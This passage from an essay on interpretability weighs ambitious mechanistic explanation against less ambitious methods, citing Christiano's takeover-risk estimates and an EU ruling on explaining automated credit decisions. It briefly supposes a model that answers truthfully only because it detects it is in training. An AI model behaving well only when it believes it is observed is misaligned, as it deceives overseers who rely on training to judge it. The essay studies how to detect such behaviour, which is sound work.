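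They mainly criticise step (4), because people have little reason to look for a mechanism they cannot understand. Emergent misalignment partly supports this criticism. The toxic persona feature is a direction in the activations of a whole layer, and researchers could use it without knowing the circuits behind it. But they found it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that came out of mechanistic interpretability.

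Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious approach in December 2025. He argued that reports of its failure were premature because researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including those in OpenAI's sparse networks. Another defender, the Alignment Research Center, can accept much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott say about complexity, because its formal explanations do not have to be simple enough for a person to read.

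In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano defends the ambitious approach as a backup plan. He thinks most current alignment research tries to influence what models learn from training, stop them from doing harm, or detect when they are misaligned, and that less ambitious interpretability mostly contributes to the first and third. He considers this work valuable, but worries that the methods could all fail together, and that developers who detected a problem might have no good way to fix it. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

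With a full explanation of a behaviour, developers might be able to fix it. If they knew why a model gave true answers during training, they could predict whether it would continue to do so elsewhere. For example, they might find that it gave true answers only because it detected that it was in training. They could then change the training to reward true answers given for the right reason.

Christiano's argument has the same form as the invented example. He estimates that the Center's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, such as from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks this is worth the effort because the possible loss is so large. His figures are guesses, and someone who thought the Center had a 0.1% chance of success instead of his 10% would reach a different conclusion. But his argument is a better defence of step (5) than any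 appeal to the principle of sufficient reason, because critics can dispute its specific numbers.

It also supports a narrower conclusion than step (5). Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding of how models behave, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods. He does not think most researchers should look for complete explanations.

The DeepMind team can find out fairly quickly whether its methods work, whereas the ambitious approach has not yet produced an explanation of even a 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*. But a team that measures its progress on chosen tasks is most likely to catch the failures that somebody thought to include. How much effort to put into each approach depends on how likely a serious failure is to be one nobody anticipated, and there is little evidence about that.

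### When someone is owed an explanation

A person refused a loan may be entitled to an explanation even if her case is ordinary and the lender has nothing to learn from it. Her claim rests on law or fairness, since she may want to correct a mistake or challenge the decision.

A person's claim to an explanation of an automated decision does not usually require a mechanistic one. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her personal data had been used, and that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. An execution trace would therefore not satisfy her claim. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which could be done without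 looking inside the model.
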